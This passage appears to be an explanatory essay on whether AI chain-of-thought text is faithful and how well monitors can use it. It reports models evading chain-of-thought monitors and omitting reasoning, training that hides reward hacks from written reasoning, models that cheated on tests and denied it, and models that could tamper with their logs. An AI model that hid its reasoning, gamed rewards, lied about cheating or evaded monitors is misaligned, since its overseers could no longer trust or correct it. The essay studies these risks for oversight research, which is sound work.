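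Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound and reflects how the model decided. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which doesn't require both. A model that writes that it will answer C because a professor said so might fail the soundness requirement, but its admission would be very useful to an investigator.

Barez and colleagues doubt that models can meet the standard, because a language model computes many things in parallel while its text is a single sequence. At best, the text describes one of several routes to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that such texts are incomplete rather than false. For part of its evidence, the researchers took texts that had failed a hint test, trained the model to forget the content of one written step, and asked the question again without a chain of thought.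 For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. One relevant step is a low bar. Still, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete text can give enough insight for a particular task, and they recommend using chains of thought to communicate, with separate checks on how the model decided.

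METR prefers to treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A reader can learn a good deal from rough workings even if they weren't written to explain anything. In METR's maths experiment, the monitor caught about 99% of clue use, even when the clue was simple enough to use without writing anything down. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, which matters a lot if misbehaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a forbidden clue, a monitor with these rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 honest runs, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real.

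METR and Barez and colleagues can both be right, because a text can be a poor account of how a model decided and still reveal one particular kind of behaviour. METR's case for relying on such a text is strongest for complicated plans, because a model would probably need to write them down to carry them out.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also valued chains of thought as evidence, but warned that they might not stay readable. They accepted that monitors reading them miss some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do, and recommended using them alongside those methods. They also asked developers to consider how their own decisions might make chains of thought less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading chains of thought can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only a model's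 actions and outputs.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models now need the scratchpad less. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on new models before release. They found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Astra was near the limit of what the test could measure, so the true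 figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, could do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring through the text will get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*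 (2026), draganover collects further evidence on perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because lower perplexity also makes models more capable.

Models' control over their chains of thought has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published a finding titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, according to 凤凰网, AISI had found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out whatever researchers told them to omit, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted. AISI also found that recent models are better at evading some monitors.

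Developers can make a model's written reasoning less honest by rewarding how it looks. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run, separate from its products, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. In a reward hack, a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

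Training can also make the text more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose text had become less useful through earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose text had not been affected in this way. But a text can help someone predict an answer without revealing what caused it, so these results support using the text for monitoring more than they support reading it as a report of what caused the answer.

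Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", though it remains the company's main bet. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The 2025 paper had asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models. The EU's code of practice now has developers file that information with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

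### Uses that survive and uses that don't

A model that solves a problem without writing anything can still write a proof afterwards, and a mathematician can still check it. Justifications therefore lose little of their usefulness when the model's reasoning is unwritten. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook medicine. The doctor can compare the explanation with the patient's symptoms and test results, wherever the diagnosis came from. Barez and colleagues object that such explanations could hide biases and encourage too much trust. That is a good reason not to judge the whole system by its explanations, but a weaker reason not to use an explanation to check a single diagnosis.

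Someone has to check the justification, though, and the people predicting student dropouts often barely looked at the AI's explanation. The facts and the policy together also have to settle the decision. Whether an invoice matches a purchase order is a matter of fact, so having to give a correct justification leaves Ines little room to favour a friend. The employers hiring a foreman had plenty of room because they could have justified choosing either candidate. In a log of decisions like theirs, every justification could pass an audit even if the decisions as a whole were biased.

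A commitment can also be useful without describing how a decision was made. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Trusting the plan without checking it is risky, but software can compare each action with the plan and stop the agent when the two differ. This check works even if the plan doesn't describe how the agent chose it. Similarly, a lender may tell an applicant that it refused her because of missed payments, when the real cause was her income. The stated reason is still useful to her if the lender approves her once she has caught up on the payments.

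People who use a reason to find the cause of a decision need that reason to be true. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide the oversight of AI into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators depend on a model's reasons more than auditors do, because auditors can often rerun the model on changed inputs instead. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies it as a static sign and reports that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for the fault in the wrong place.

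Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. The reasoning that a model writes while it works has been more revealing. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the traces and logs from recent incidents contained a lot of evidence, but recommends treating them as untrusted input because a model could tamper with them to hide something.

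Monitoring depends only partly on whether the text describes the decision. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can flag this without trusting the rest of the text. But innocent-looking text is reassuring only if the model would have needed to write out its reasoning to misbehave. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. However, if Astra's results in maths carry over to other kinds of problem, a task that takes a person half an hour may no longer count as long.

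True reports of how a decision was made matter most when people want to hold someone accountable for unfair treatment. US lending rules already require them when a lender refuses credit, and O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise. An applicant who suspects discrimination gains little from learning that her missed payments were real and that the policy allowed a refusal, since a lender who had turned her down for her race could have told her the same thing.
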